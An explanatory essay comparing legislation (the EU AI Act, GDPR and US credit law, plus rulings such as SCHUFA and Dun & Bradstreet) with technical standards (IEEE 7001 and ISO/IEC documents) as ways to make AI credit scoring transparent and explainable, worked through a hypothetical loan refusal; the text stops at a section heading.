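# Technical standards or legislation as the route to AI explainability and transparency

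## Transparency, explainability and the two routes to them

Transparency means giving people information about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as its purpose, limits, data and performance, or the fact that AI is in use. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for how a system reached an output, in terms a person can use. A society can pursue both through legislation, which places binding duties on the organisations that make or use AI. It can also use technical standards, which are documents of requirements or guidance that experts agree on in a standards body. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union (EU) combines the two routes. Its main AI law sets duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to standards.

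### Information about a system, reasons for an output

A bank might use an AI system bought from a software vendor to help decide on consumer loans. The system calculates a score from an applicant's income and payment history, and a loan officer sees that score when making the decision. If the officer refuses the loan, the bank could send the applicant a leaflet stating that it uses AI scoring, what data the vendor trained the system on and how often the system misjudges borrowers. All of that might be true and useful, but the applicant would still not know why the loan was refused. The bank could instead write that two missed card payments last spring lowered the score most. The applicant could dispute that reason (perhaps the payments were somebody else's), but would not learn how well the system works in general.

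The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes transparency from explainability in much the same way. In its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency covers disclosing that AI is in use and helping people understand how developers build, train and operate it. It does not generally extend to sharing source code or proprietary datasets. Explainability means that people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it, well enough to challenge it. The OECD acknowledges that requiring explanations may mean limiting some systems to a number of variables that humans can follow, which can reduce accuracy, and that the extra expense may fall hardest on small firms.

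Official documents differ on whether explainability is part of transparency. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Recital 27 of the EU's AI law, reprinted in the online guide *Transparency Obligations*, defines transparency to include "appropriate traceability and explainability". Anyone who meets a "transparency" duty in EU law therefore has to check whether it requires a reason or only a notice. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy documents and standards from the EU, the US and the UK. They found coarse notions of explanation in many of the policies, and no consensus on the definition of explainability among the people who write AI standards.

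### Who needs to know what

An explanation that serves one person can be useless to another. Nannini and colleagues distinguish the person subject to a decision, who needs grounds for contesting it, from the auditor, who has to judge whether a system is ready for use, and the developer, who is looking for bugs. In the loan case, the refused applicant needs the reasons for the refusal in plain words. The bank needs to know what a given score means, which borrowers the system tends to misjudge and when a loan officer should overrule it. An auditor needs test results, technical documentation and logs to check the vendor's claims independently.

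The public, meaning journalists, researchers and anyone who may later want a loan, needs to know that such systems exist, who supplies them and whether some groups fare worse under them. A register is one way to inform people outside the private exchange between vendor, bank and borrower. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the entries that certain providers must make in an EU database but kept the duty to register, on the ground that public accountability depends on it. The duty covers systems whose use is on the Act's list of risky uses but which their providers judge to pose no significant risk.

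The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, calls the vendor the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The scoring tool is a high-risk AI system, a class that covers certain regulated products and a list of risky uses, including credit scoring and hiring. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a system that turns payment behaviour and income into a number to support decisions on consumer credit or a mortgage. An assistant that only helps the applicant fill in the form is not high-risk. If that assistant is a chatbot, Article 50 of the Act, as the European Commission summarises it, requires the provider to ensure that people are told they are interacting with AI,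 which is a form of transparency that involves no explanation.

Information about the scoring tool has to pass from the vendor to the bank, and from the bank to the applicant. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text of the Act as it stood in July 2026, requires the vendor to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, how it performs on specific groups of people. *Article 86* of the same text gives the applicant a right to obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. These duties don't quite match. The vendor has to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", but the bank owes the applicant an explanation whether or not the product has such features, unless an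 exception applies or another EU law already grants the right. A bank that chooses a product carelessly could therefore struggle to give the explanation it owes.

### Laws, standards and the bodies that write them

Parliaments and governments make legislation. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt it. The law then binds everyone within its scope, including companies that lobbied against it. A vendor that ignores the AI Act risks a fine of up to EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm VdA's edition of the Act. That maximum is for the gravest infringements and would not apply to a gap in the instructions for use.

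Committees of experts write technical standards, which can look much like statutes. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains the verbs used in standards: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company that disregards a "shall" may lose customers, but it breaks no law by doing so. If a bank wrote the standard into its purchase contract, it can sue the vendor for breach. An applicant the bank refused normally cannot sue for that breach, because the applicant is not a party to the contract.

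Who takes part in writing a standard, and who votes on it, depends on the body that runs the committee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide, with national standards bodies as their members. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and EU law recognises them and the telecommunications body ETSI as the European standardisation organisations. All five are private associations. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that experts enter through a national body, that their institution pays a membership fee, and that industry is the largest stakeholder group at ISO. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also issues formal standards, but individuals and companies vote there directly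 rather than through national delegations.

These bodies are formal because of their procedures, which Hallensleben (2025) describes in *Generative AI and international standardization* as chair of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts European AI standards. Members work on a draft until they are nearly unanimous, and committee officers have a duty to seek out affected groups that are not represented. Hallensleben acknowledges that practice falls short of this, since large companies can pay full-time standards staff while academics and civil society groups struggle to pay for travel.

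An industry consortium is under no such duty. Companies with a common interest set one up, choose its rules and publish what they agree on. One example is the Content Authenticity Initiative, which works on recording where digital content came from. Trade associations do similar work. ITI (2022), which represents technology companies, issued guidance distinguishing transparency, explainability and disclosure. Such documents can spread quickly because they need to satisfy only the members, and formal committees may later borrow from them. They have no special standing in EU law, and neither does NIST's framework, although a government agency wrote it.

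### The European division of labour since 1985

Europe adopted a way of combining law and standards four decades ago. Differing national product rules were obstructing trade, and the European Community had been trying to replace them with directives that set out detailed technical rules for each product. The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) limited future directives to the essential requirements that a product must meet, chiefly for safety. Standards organisations would draw up voluntary technical specifications, and national authorities would have to presume that a product made to a harmonised standard met the essential requirements. A manufacturer could depart from the standards, but would then have to prove that its product met those requirements.

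That may not be very voluntary in practice. Gornet and Maxwell cite an Advocate General, an official who advises the judges at the EU's Court of Justice, who argued that no manufacturer would run the commercial risk of taking on the burden of proof. This seems about right for a small vendor of loan-scoring software, but it may be too strong for a large company with its own lawyers and test laboratories.

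The EU recast the scheme in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, and the AI Act applies it to AI. Article 13 requires the loan-scoring system to be "sufficiently transparent". Harmonised standards, which the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's formal request, are meant to supply the detail. They trigger the presumption of conformity once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a 2026 paper, reports that over 1,000 experts contribute, across five working groups of JTC 21 and the national bodies.

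AI strains this design in at least two ways. First, the AI Act's requirements seem to depend on standards more heavily than the original scheme intended. The 1985 resolution called for essential requirements precise enough for certifiers to apply immediately, even without a standard, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for systems such as loan scoring to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. Second, as Gornet and Maxwell point out, the EU had never before used these product-safety tools to attest compliance with fundamental rights. How much explanation a bank owes to someone it has turned down is a different sort of question from how hot a kettle handle may get, which a committee of engineers can settle.

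### The case for each route

Hallensleben's argument for leading with standards is that lawmakers often lack specialist expertise and take years to negotiate a complex law, while ISO and IEC have the specialists and can in many cases work somewhat faster. Bisconti and Galisai add that a legal duty remains a general principle until somebody breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks. For transparency, that means notices, system descriptions and logs with fixed fields, which outsiders can compare across products. Without them, every vendor invents its own form of proof, and auditors have to learn each one. Standards are also easier to revise, since a committee can reopen its own document, whereas under the 1985 scheme only a new directive could alter an essential requirement. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) says the EU separates legal requirements from technical standards for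 this reason, to keep the law technology-neutral and future-proof. Unlike a statute, a standard can also be used across jurisdictions. The United States and China both take part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and by Gornet and Maxwell's count almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. A vendor could therefore hope to prepare one set of documentation for many markets.

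Supporters of legislation argue first that a voluntary standard gives applicants no legal claim against anyone. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why an algorithm made a decision, on credit or insurance for instance, cannot challenge it if it is mistaken or discriminatory. It wants the right in Article 86 to be strong enough for them to do so. Legislation also binds the companies with the most to hide, which are the least likely to follow a standard voluntarily. It is also made by legislators whom voters can remove, whereas standards committees are unelected, and Hallensleben concedes that standardisation "is not democratic". Gornet and Maxwell take this argument furthest, pointing out that fairness has many mathematical definitions, some of which conflict, so a standard that chose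 one for loan scoring would determine which applicants bear the errors. They would let standards supply common terms and methods of measurement, and leave the choice of definition and the acceptable level of unfairness to regulators and judges.

Few people in this debate want only technical standards or only legislation, but they disagree about which should lead. The answer depends on which would sooner give loan applicants, banks, auditors and the public information they can use. It also depends on what justifies requiring public authorities to presume that private experts have correctly decided what counts as a sufficiently transparent loan-scoring system.

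## How legislation creates a duty to explain

A legal duty to explain must specify who owes the explanation, to whom and when, and what that person can do if it never comes. Three laws matter most for the bank and the applicant it refused. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of information about identifiable people and includes a few short provisions on automated decisions. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

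| Provision | Who owes whom | What | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Bank or credit agency to the person scored | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | On request, since 2018 | Complaint to the data protection authority, lawsuit, damages |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bank or credit agency to the person scored | No solely automated decision, or else safeguards such as human review | Since 2018 | The same |
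| AI Act, Article 13 | Vendor to bank | An interpretable system with instructions for use | From 2 December 2027 for loan scoring | Fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Bank to applicant | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, since 2 August 2026 on paper | Complaint to a market surveillance authority, national penalties |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Specific principal reasons for refusal | Notice within 30 days of a completed application | Lawsuit, actual and punitive damages |

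### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A bank relying on a contract or consent must still let the applicant have a person intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) makes this possible by letting anyone subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights depend on whether a solely automated decision took place, and credit agencies could argue that they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision.

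SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, used that defence. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a woman applied for a EUR 5,000 loan from TeamBank in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank read as a "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of payment problems. When she asked why, SCHUFA listed the kinds of data it generally uses and kept the rest confidential.

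The EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case in December 2023. According to the introductory note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the judges had to interpret Article 22 for scores that predict whether someone will pay. They held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives it draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant might have got no explanation, since the bank usually doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency, which does, would have had no duty to tell her.

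The ruling also made Article 22 usable as a prohibition. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The authority barred KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. An explanation would not have remedied the breach.

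Applicants may find it harder to prove that a bank drew strongly on a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, heard the case of a woman who had asked bank after bank for loans of about EUR 2,500 to 3,000 and been refused, mostly without reasons. The scoring agency argued that she had to show the score was decisive each time. The court presumed that it was, because banks pay for these scores and it would be very unusual for anyone in mass-market lending to review a refusal individually. The agency could have rebutted the presumption but offered no evidence. The woman still had to prove that a particular bank had refused her a particular loan.

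Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), required that last step in a June 2026 ruling. A man had asked a credit agency about a score that a mail-order company looked up in 2019. The lower court considered it sufficient that such scores could determine whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. The higher court overturned the judgment because the lower court had not established that the company made any decision about him. Under this reading, people must be turned down or suffer some comparable effect before they can use Article 15(1)(h), so they can't use it to find out in advance how a lender would judge them.

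### What a usable explanation contains

The dispute in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, referred to as CK, a contract for EUR 10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to her. The company pleaded trade secrecy in court and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. When she tried to enforce the 2019 judgment, the City of Vienna refused because it considered that the company had already told her enough, so she sued again.

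The Vienna court hearing this second case asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert said the company should give CK the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert said it should also give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

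The Court of Justice took a different view. It held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it reached, a point legal scholars had disputed for years. Starting from Article 22, it reasoned that a person cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the information must be good enough for that purpose. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets that requirement. The company must still provide an explanation if the system is complex.

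The Court suggested that for credit scores it may be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A loan applicant might be told, "Without the two missed payments, your score would have been above our limit." The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough for CK. It did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the favorable result it had reported to her and the one the phone company acted on, if the Vienna court found that there was a difference.

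CK also wanted to verify what the company told her, and the judgment gives her less on this point. She can check her own data under the general right of access, but the Court didn't adopt the expert's list, and checking the calculation itself seems to require an authority or a judge. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret of the company or a third party, which the Court found incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The bank therefore can't simply refuse access by citing its vendor's trade secrets, and if the vendor has told it nothing, it may have nothing to show the authority either.

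### Turning the test into an order

National judges have had to turn this into instructions a company can carry out. Austria's Federal Administrative Court did so rather loosely in May 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a credit agency had sent a consumer a three-page reply, denied making automated decisions and claimed trade secrecy, but did not submit the supposedly secret material despite repeated requests. The judges gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedures and principles it had applied, an order that largely repeats the Court of Justice's formula.

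LG Bayreuth's order was far more exact. For every score on a long list, the agency had to state what data it had used and, for each item, what the score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to leave them out together and report the combined effect. The court also awarded the woman EUR 3,000 for non-material harm. But she lost most of her other requests and had to pay three quarters of the costs.

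A hypothetical scorecard shows why the court added the rule about similar items, and where the method fails. Suppose the bank lends at 600 points and the applicant has 560. The model deducts 60 points if it finds any missed payments, however many, and she has two. Leaving out either one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the deduction, but leaving out both raises her score to 620. The court's rule covers this case. Now suppose that either a missed card payment or a returned direct debit triggers the same single deduction, and she has one of each. The agency could argue that the two are not similar and truthfully report that neither had any effect.

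The court's order also doesn't specify what value should replace an omitted item, such as income. If leaving out income means giving it zero points, the applicant's score drops to 440, and her income appears to have helped her. If it means giving her the 190 points that a typical successful borrower gets, her score rises to 630, and income becomes the biggest reason for the refusal. The agency could honestly use either calculation, so even an order this precise leaves it a choice that can reverse the explanation.

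The Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case to the EU Court of Justice issued its own judgment in late 2025. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on the woman's score of 85.96%, explain how changes to them would alter the score, and say why it counted as a high risk, but may keep the formula secret. According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, abstract or general information is not enough, and the regional data protection authority must act against SCHUFA but may choose how.

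German judges disagree about claims of this kind. Some have dismissed them because they saw no automated decision, or because they accepted that the weightings are trade secrets. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* describes a separate Austrian judgment from June 2026, which held that general economic statistics fed into a score are not the consumer's personal data, so the consumer cannot get them under the general right of access. Whether the agency must disclose them as part of the logic under Article 15(1)(h) remained open.

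### The AI Act's two duties

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the vendor to supply instructions for use and a system whose output the bank can interpret. The system must also be transparent enough for the provider and deployer to meet their duties under Section 3 of Chapter III. The bank owes the applicant an explanation under Article 86, which is outside that section. This may help explain the mismatch between the two articles. A vendor could argue that it designed the product for every duty Article 13 refers to, and that explaining a decision to an applicant is not one of them.

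The vendor faces a greater risk from the authorities than from the applicant, who has no right to see the instructions for use. The amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets a maximum fine of EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers who breach their obligations. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones, so a start-up with a turnover of EUR 2 million faces a fine of at most EUR 60,000.

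Article 86 covers applicants whom the GDPR can miss. It applies to any decision the bank takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so applicants keep the right even when a loan officer genuinely considers each case. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but the applicant's own view counts in judging whether it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right, so it seems to leave fully automated refusals largely to the GDPR.

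Enforcement of Article 86 is weaker than that of Article 13. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't require it to get the applicant an answer. Article 86 is also not among the provisions that carry the EUR 15 million maximum fine, so any penalty depends on each member state's rules.

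On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers Article 13 but not the chapter containing Article 86. It may still have little effect before the later date, since the right exists only for high-risk systems and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installed its scoring tool in 2026 and left the design alone might therefore not have to give an explanation under Article 86 even in 2030. A court could well read an individual right more generously, but the bank would have a reasonable argument based on the wording.

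### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. Two years later, four decades before ISO and IEC set up their committee on AI, it added a duty to give reasons for adverse action, a legal term that includes refusing a loan. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either state the reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be specific. The regulation expressly treats it as insufficient to write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Applicants can sue for actual damages and, in an individual case, up to USD 10,000 in punitive damages.

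The official commentary on Regulation B describes how lenders may choose reasons from a scoring system. Under one accepted method, the lender compares the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. If these people average 190 points for income and 180 for payment history, the applicant on the invented scorecard is 70 points short on income and 40 on payment history, so the American notice would list income first. A counterfactual of the kind the Court of Justice suggested could as easily have cited the missed payments, since she would have passed without them. The notice might lead her to wait for a pay rise, while the counterfactual might lead her to dispute an entry in her file.

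The American rules are also precise only up to a point. The commentary sensibly regards giving more than four reasons as unlikely to help, but it also lets a lender write "length of residence" in the notice without saying that the residence was too short. The applicant may then have to guess in which direction the factor counted.

The CFPB extended these rules to AI through guidance. In 2022 it took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot state specific reasons, and in 2023 that a lender may not tick the nearest box on the sample form if that box isn't the real reason. The agency can withdraw this guidance, but the duty itself is in the Act. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, a doctrine under which a neutral-looking criterion can be unlawful because it excludes one group more than others. The proposal left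 the notice rules alone but would limit what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. Someone rejected for length of residence, for example, could no longer use the regulation to argue that the criterion falls hardest on recent immigrants.

### What the refused applicant can demand

The applicant's rights under the GDPR depend partly on how the loan officer uses the score. If the officer follows it almost every time, there is a good case that the score was the decision, although the SCHUFA judgment concerned an outside agency and here the bank runs the software itself. The applicant could then ask the bank which data it used and how they affected the result, have a person review the refusal, and contest it. If the two missed payments were somebody else's, the applicant could also have the record corrected. If the officer seriously weighs each application, Article 22 does not apply,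 and on the Austrian reading neither does Article 15(1)(h), but the applicant can still see their own data and have errors corrected.

If the bank adds real human judgement, as most people would want, it no longer has to explain the score, which creates a strange incentive. Article 86 in principle requires an explanation in these cases too, subject to the doubts about its dates, but its wording is less demanding. To explain "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision", the bank might have to name the missed payments, or it might equally be allowed to say that the score counted for about half and that income and existing debts made up the rest. An American applicant would get the principal reasons whatever the officer did, without having to know that an algorithm was involved.

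None of the three laws specifies how many factors the bank must name, or which of several true counterfactuals it should give. The applicant might have passed with no missed payments, with EUR 400 more income a month, or with a smaller loan request, and the bank can choose the explanation least embarrassing to itself. Under these laws, the applicant also learns little about how often the system misjudges borrowers. The bank receives that information under Article 13, but nothing in Article 86 clearly obliges the bank to pass it on.

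### Whether vague duties produce empty notices

One objection is that companies answer a vague duty with vague text, and the early record in Europe supports it. Dun & Bradstreet told a customer who had been turned down because of its assessment that it weighted her data equally. SCHUFA sent out standard descriptions, which the data protection authority in Hesse found sufficient in June 2020, according to PPC Land. So for some years the regulator that should have made the duty specific accepted generic explanations. Not everyone expected the Court of Justice to change this. A month after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) asked in *Explaining credit scores* whether it really enhances transparency.

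Supporters of legislation can argue that courts have made the GDPR's wording more specific. The regulation has required "meaningful information" since 2018. By the end of 2025, judges had ruled out bare formulas and generic descriptions, limited the use of trade secrets and, in two German cases, told an agency how to show the influence of individual factors. However, this took the SCHUFA applicant more than seven years from the refused loan, and most people won't go to court over a phone contract. The rulings are also concentrated in credit scoring, where a few large agencies process millions of people and each judgment matters to all of them. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm can invoke the same principles but has fewer rulings to cite.

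Companies may also make changes that go beyond the case at hand. In April 2025, two months after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, SCHUFA announced a new score with 12 published criteria in place of more than 250 possible factors, so that people can add up their own points. Whether the litigation caused this is uncertain, but the court in Wiesbaden used the announcement against SCHUFA, seeing little reason for secrecy about the old score when the company was promising openness about the new one. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about a quarter of the companies that bought its industry scores had switched. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) has collected complaints from people whose rating fell under the new score although their finances had not changed, and who could not see why. The published points show them how SCHUFA calculates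 the score, but not why it now rates the same history lower.

The American experience suggests that a statute's general wording matters less than whether anyone writes detailed rules to accompany it. Regulation B and its commentary gave lenders those rules, so applicants did not need a lawsuit to establish that "insufficient score" is not an adequate reason. In the EU, harmonised standards are meant to do the same for Article 13 of the AI Act. They cannot do it in the same way for Article 86, because the Act's presumption of conformity applies to the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 86 is not one of them. A bank that follows every cited standard will still have to persuade an authority or a judge that its explanation to the applicant was clear and meaningful.

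## How technical standards specify transparency and explainability

Documents cited as standards on AI transparency differ widely in how much they add to the general wording of Article 13. Some set requirements that a product can fail to meet. Others only define terms or describe methods, so a vendor could advertise that it "follows international standards on AI transparency" without having disclosed anything.

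### A scale from 0 to 5

IEEE 7001 is the most direct attempt to make transparency something an assessor can check. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the IEEE later ratified it. The standard applies to robots and to software that makes decisions with varying amounts of human involvement, and the 2021 paper lists loan recommendation systems among the products covered.

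The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and suited to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. By this definition, a clear user manual contributes to explainability even if it doesn't give the reasons for any individual score. A vendor and a refused applicant could easily mean different things by "explainability".

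Because people's needs differ, the drafters distinguished five groups instead of setting a single overall score: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level above 0 describes a property of the system or its documentation, and the assessor only has to decide whether that property is demonstrably present. In shortened form, the levels for robots look like this for two of the groups:

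| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's previous action | A log in an open or industry format that includes high-level decisions |
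| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if" questions | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users don't build on each other this way, so a maker can offer a simulation instead of a manual. The drafters based level 1 on what they expected well-designed products to provide already, and deliberately set the higher levels beyond common practice. Levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond what robots could do in 2021.

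Levels 3 and 4 are much easier to reach with a simple scorecard, like the invented one on which the applicant got 560 points and needed 600. At level 3, the loan officer could click on the score and see that missed payments had lowered it by 60 points. At level 4, the officer could test a counterfactual by removing the missed payments, which would raise the score to 620.

### Scoring a teddy bear

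Winfield and colleagues illustrate a transparency assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet connection to a chatbot. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared for them, and that hackers might get into it. It also found that nobody could properly investigate an accident, because the bear kept no record of events. For the transparency assessment, they assume the maker has since added a recorder.

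The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual that covers these risks and the maker offers an interactive visual guide online. It reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys and a description of how the maker validated the system. It also reaches level 2 for investigators because of the new recorder, and for lawyers because they can obtain the risk assessment.

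The result is a profile with no total and no pass mark. A buyer can see that the bear has no function for explaining what it has just done, since it lacks level 3 for users. The standard doesn't prescribe a level for any type of product, so whether a toy should have such a function is a matter for the risk assessment. A buyer can also see that the recorder raised the bear's score for investigators, which would presumably have been 0 without it.

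The threshold for compliance is very low, since a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The loan vendor could write a decent manual for loan officers, do nothing for any other group, and truthfully claim compliance. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare claim misleading and want sellers to give the whole profile, but a customer who reads only "compliant" in a brochure won't know that the claim is misleading.

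IEEE 7001 is probably more useful to a buyer who states the levels in advance. In a second example, a fictional maker of cleaning robots for hospitals decides which levels its new product needs and records why it doesn't need the others. Users don't need a "why" function, for instance, because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. A bank could likewise write "level 3 for users" into its purchase contract and reject any product that displays only a total, so a vendor that didn't meet the requirement would lose the sale.

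The refused applicant fits awkwardly into the five groups. She doesn't operate the system, so she seems to belong with the general public. For that group, level 1 requires the system to identify itself as automated, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. This suits someone who meets a robot in a hospital corridor, but it is hard to see where a reason for refusing a loan would fit. Winfield and colleagues hoped that others would write branches of the standard for particular fields such as healthcare, and a branch for credit could give applicants their own scale.

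### A vocabulary and a catalogue of methods

ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO and IEC published in November 2025, is a vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) arranges the things an organisation could disclose under four broad headings:

- Context covers society and the environment, including labour practices and the needs of consumers.
- System covers what the product is for, what it can't do, which uses the provider recommends or rules out, and how it performs, including in comparison with alternatives.
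- Model covers the algorithm, the features it extracts from the input data, and even the hardware it runs on.
- Dataset covers where the data came from, its biases and limitations, and how the developers prepared it.

The stated purpose is to "assist" organisations with identifying and addressing transparency needs. The scope doesn't oblige a vendor to fill in any of the headings or show the result to anyone. The free preview ends after two definitions, and the full text costs CHF 181 in ISO's catalogue, so people who haven't bought it can't check whether a "shall" appears later. If one does, it more likely governs how to use the taxonomy than how much to disclose.

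A shared vocabulary still lets the bank compare two vendors' entries under "functional correctness", and ISO/IEC presents the taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) records that CEN and CENELEC have adopted the taxonomy unchanged. That adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), describes methods and gives guidance on where each applies. It is a technical specification (TS), a type of document that ISO and IEC can publish while a subject is still developing. It covers explanations given as numbers, pictures, text, examples and interactive tools, and distinguishes methods for analysing a finished model from models that people can interpret directly. Because it is a catalogue of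 methods, a vendor can't violate it, even by choosing an unsuitable one.

Unlike IEEE 7001, the specification clearly includes the refused applicant, under the term "AI subject". Judging by the contents list, this role appears to get little space. The objectives of eight roles, including the AI subject, the auditor and the regulator, share a single page, while methods for explaining a finished model take up about nine.

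ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft specification distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected a decision, while a justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part. The draft counts either as an explanation once somebody has expressed it in a way that humans can understand.

Suppose the scoring tool marked the applicant down for her two missed payments and did not consider how long she had been in her job. She started it in March, and some lenders would refuse her for that alone. A letter citing her short employment would therefore offer a justification, which counts as an explanation in the draft's sense, even though it isn't why the tool gave her a low score. She might stay in the job for a year, apply again and be refused because of the same missed payments.

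The Court of Justice's "actually applied" test should rule that letter out. A survey of methods does need a term that covers everything researchers call an explanation, and ISO/IEC's definition is not advice to send such a letter. Still, if the published version kept this wording, a vendor could sell a tool that produces only justifications and cite an international document that calls them explanations.

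The bank can protect itself by using the same vocabulary to specify rationales in its contract. It could also require what the draft calls "simulatability", meaning that people can work out the system's output by applying the criteria in their heads. A short points scorecard would meet that requirement, unlike a large neural network.

### Four principles without a pass mark
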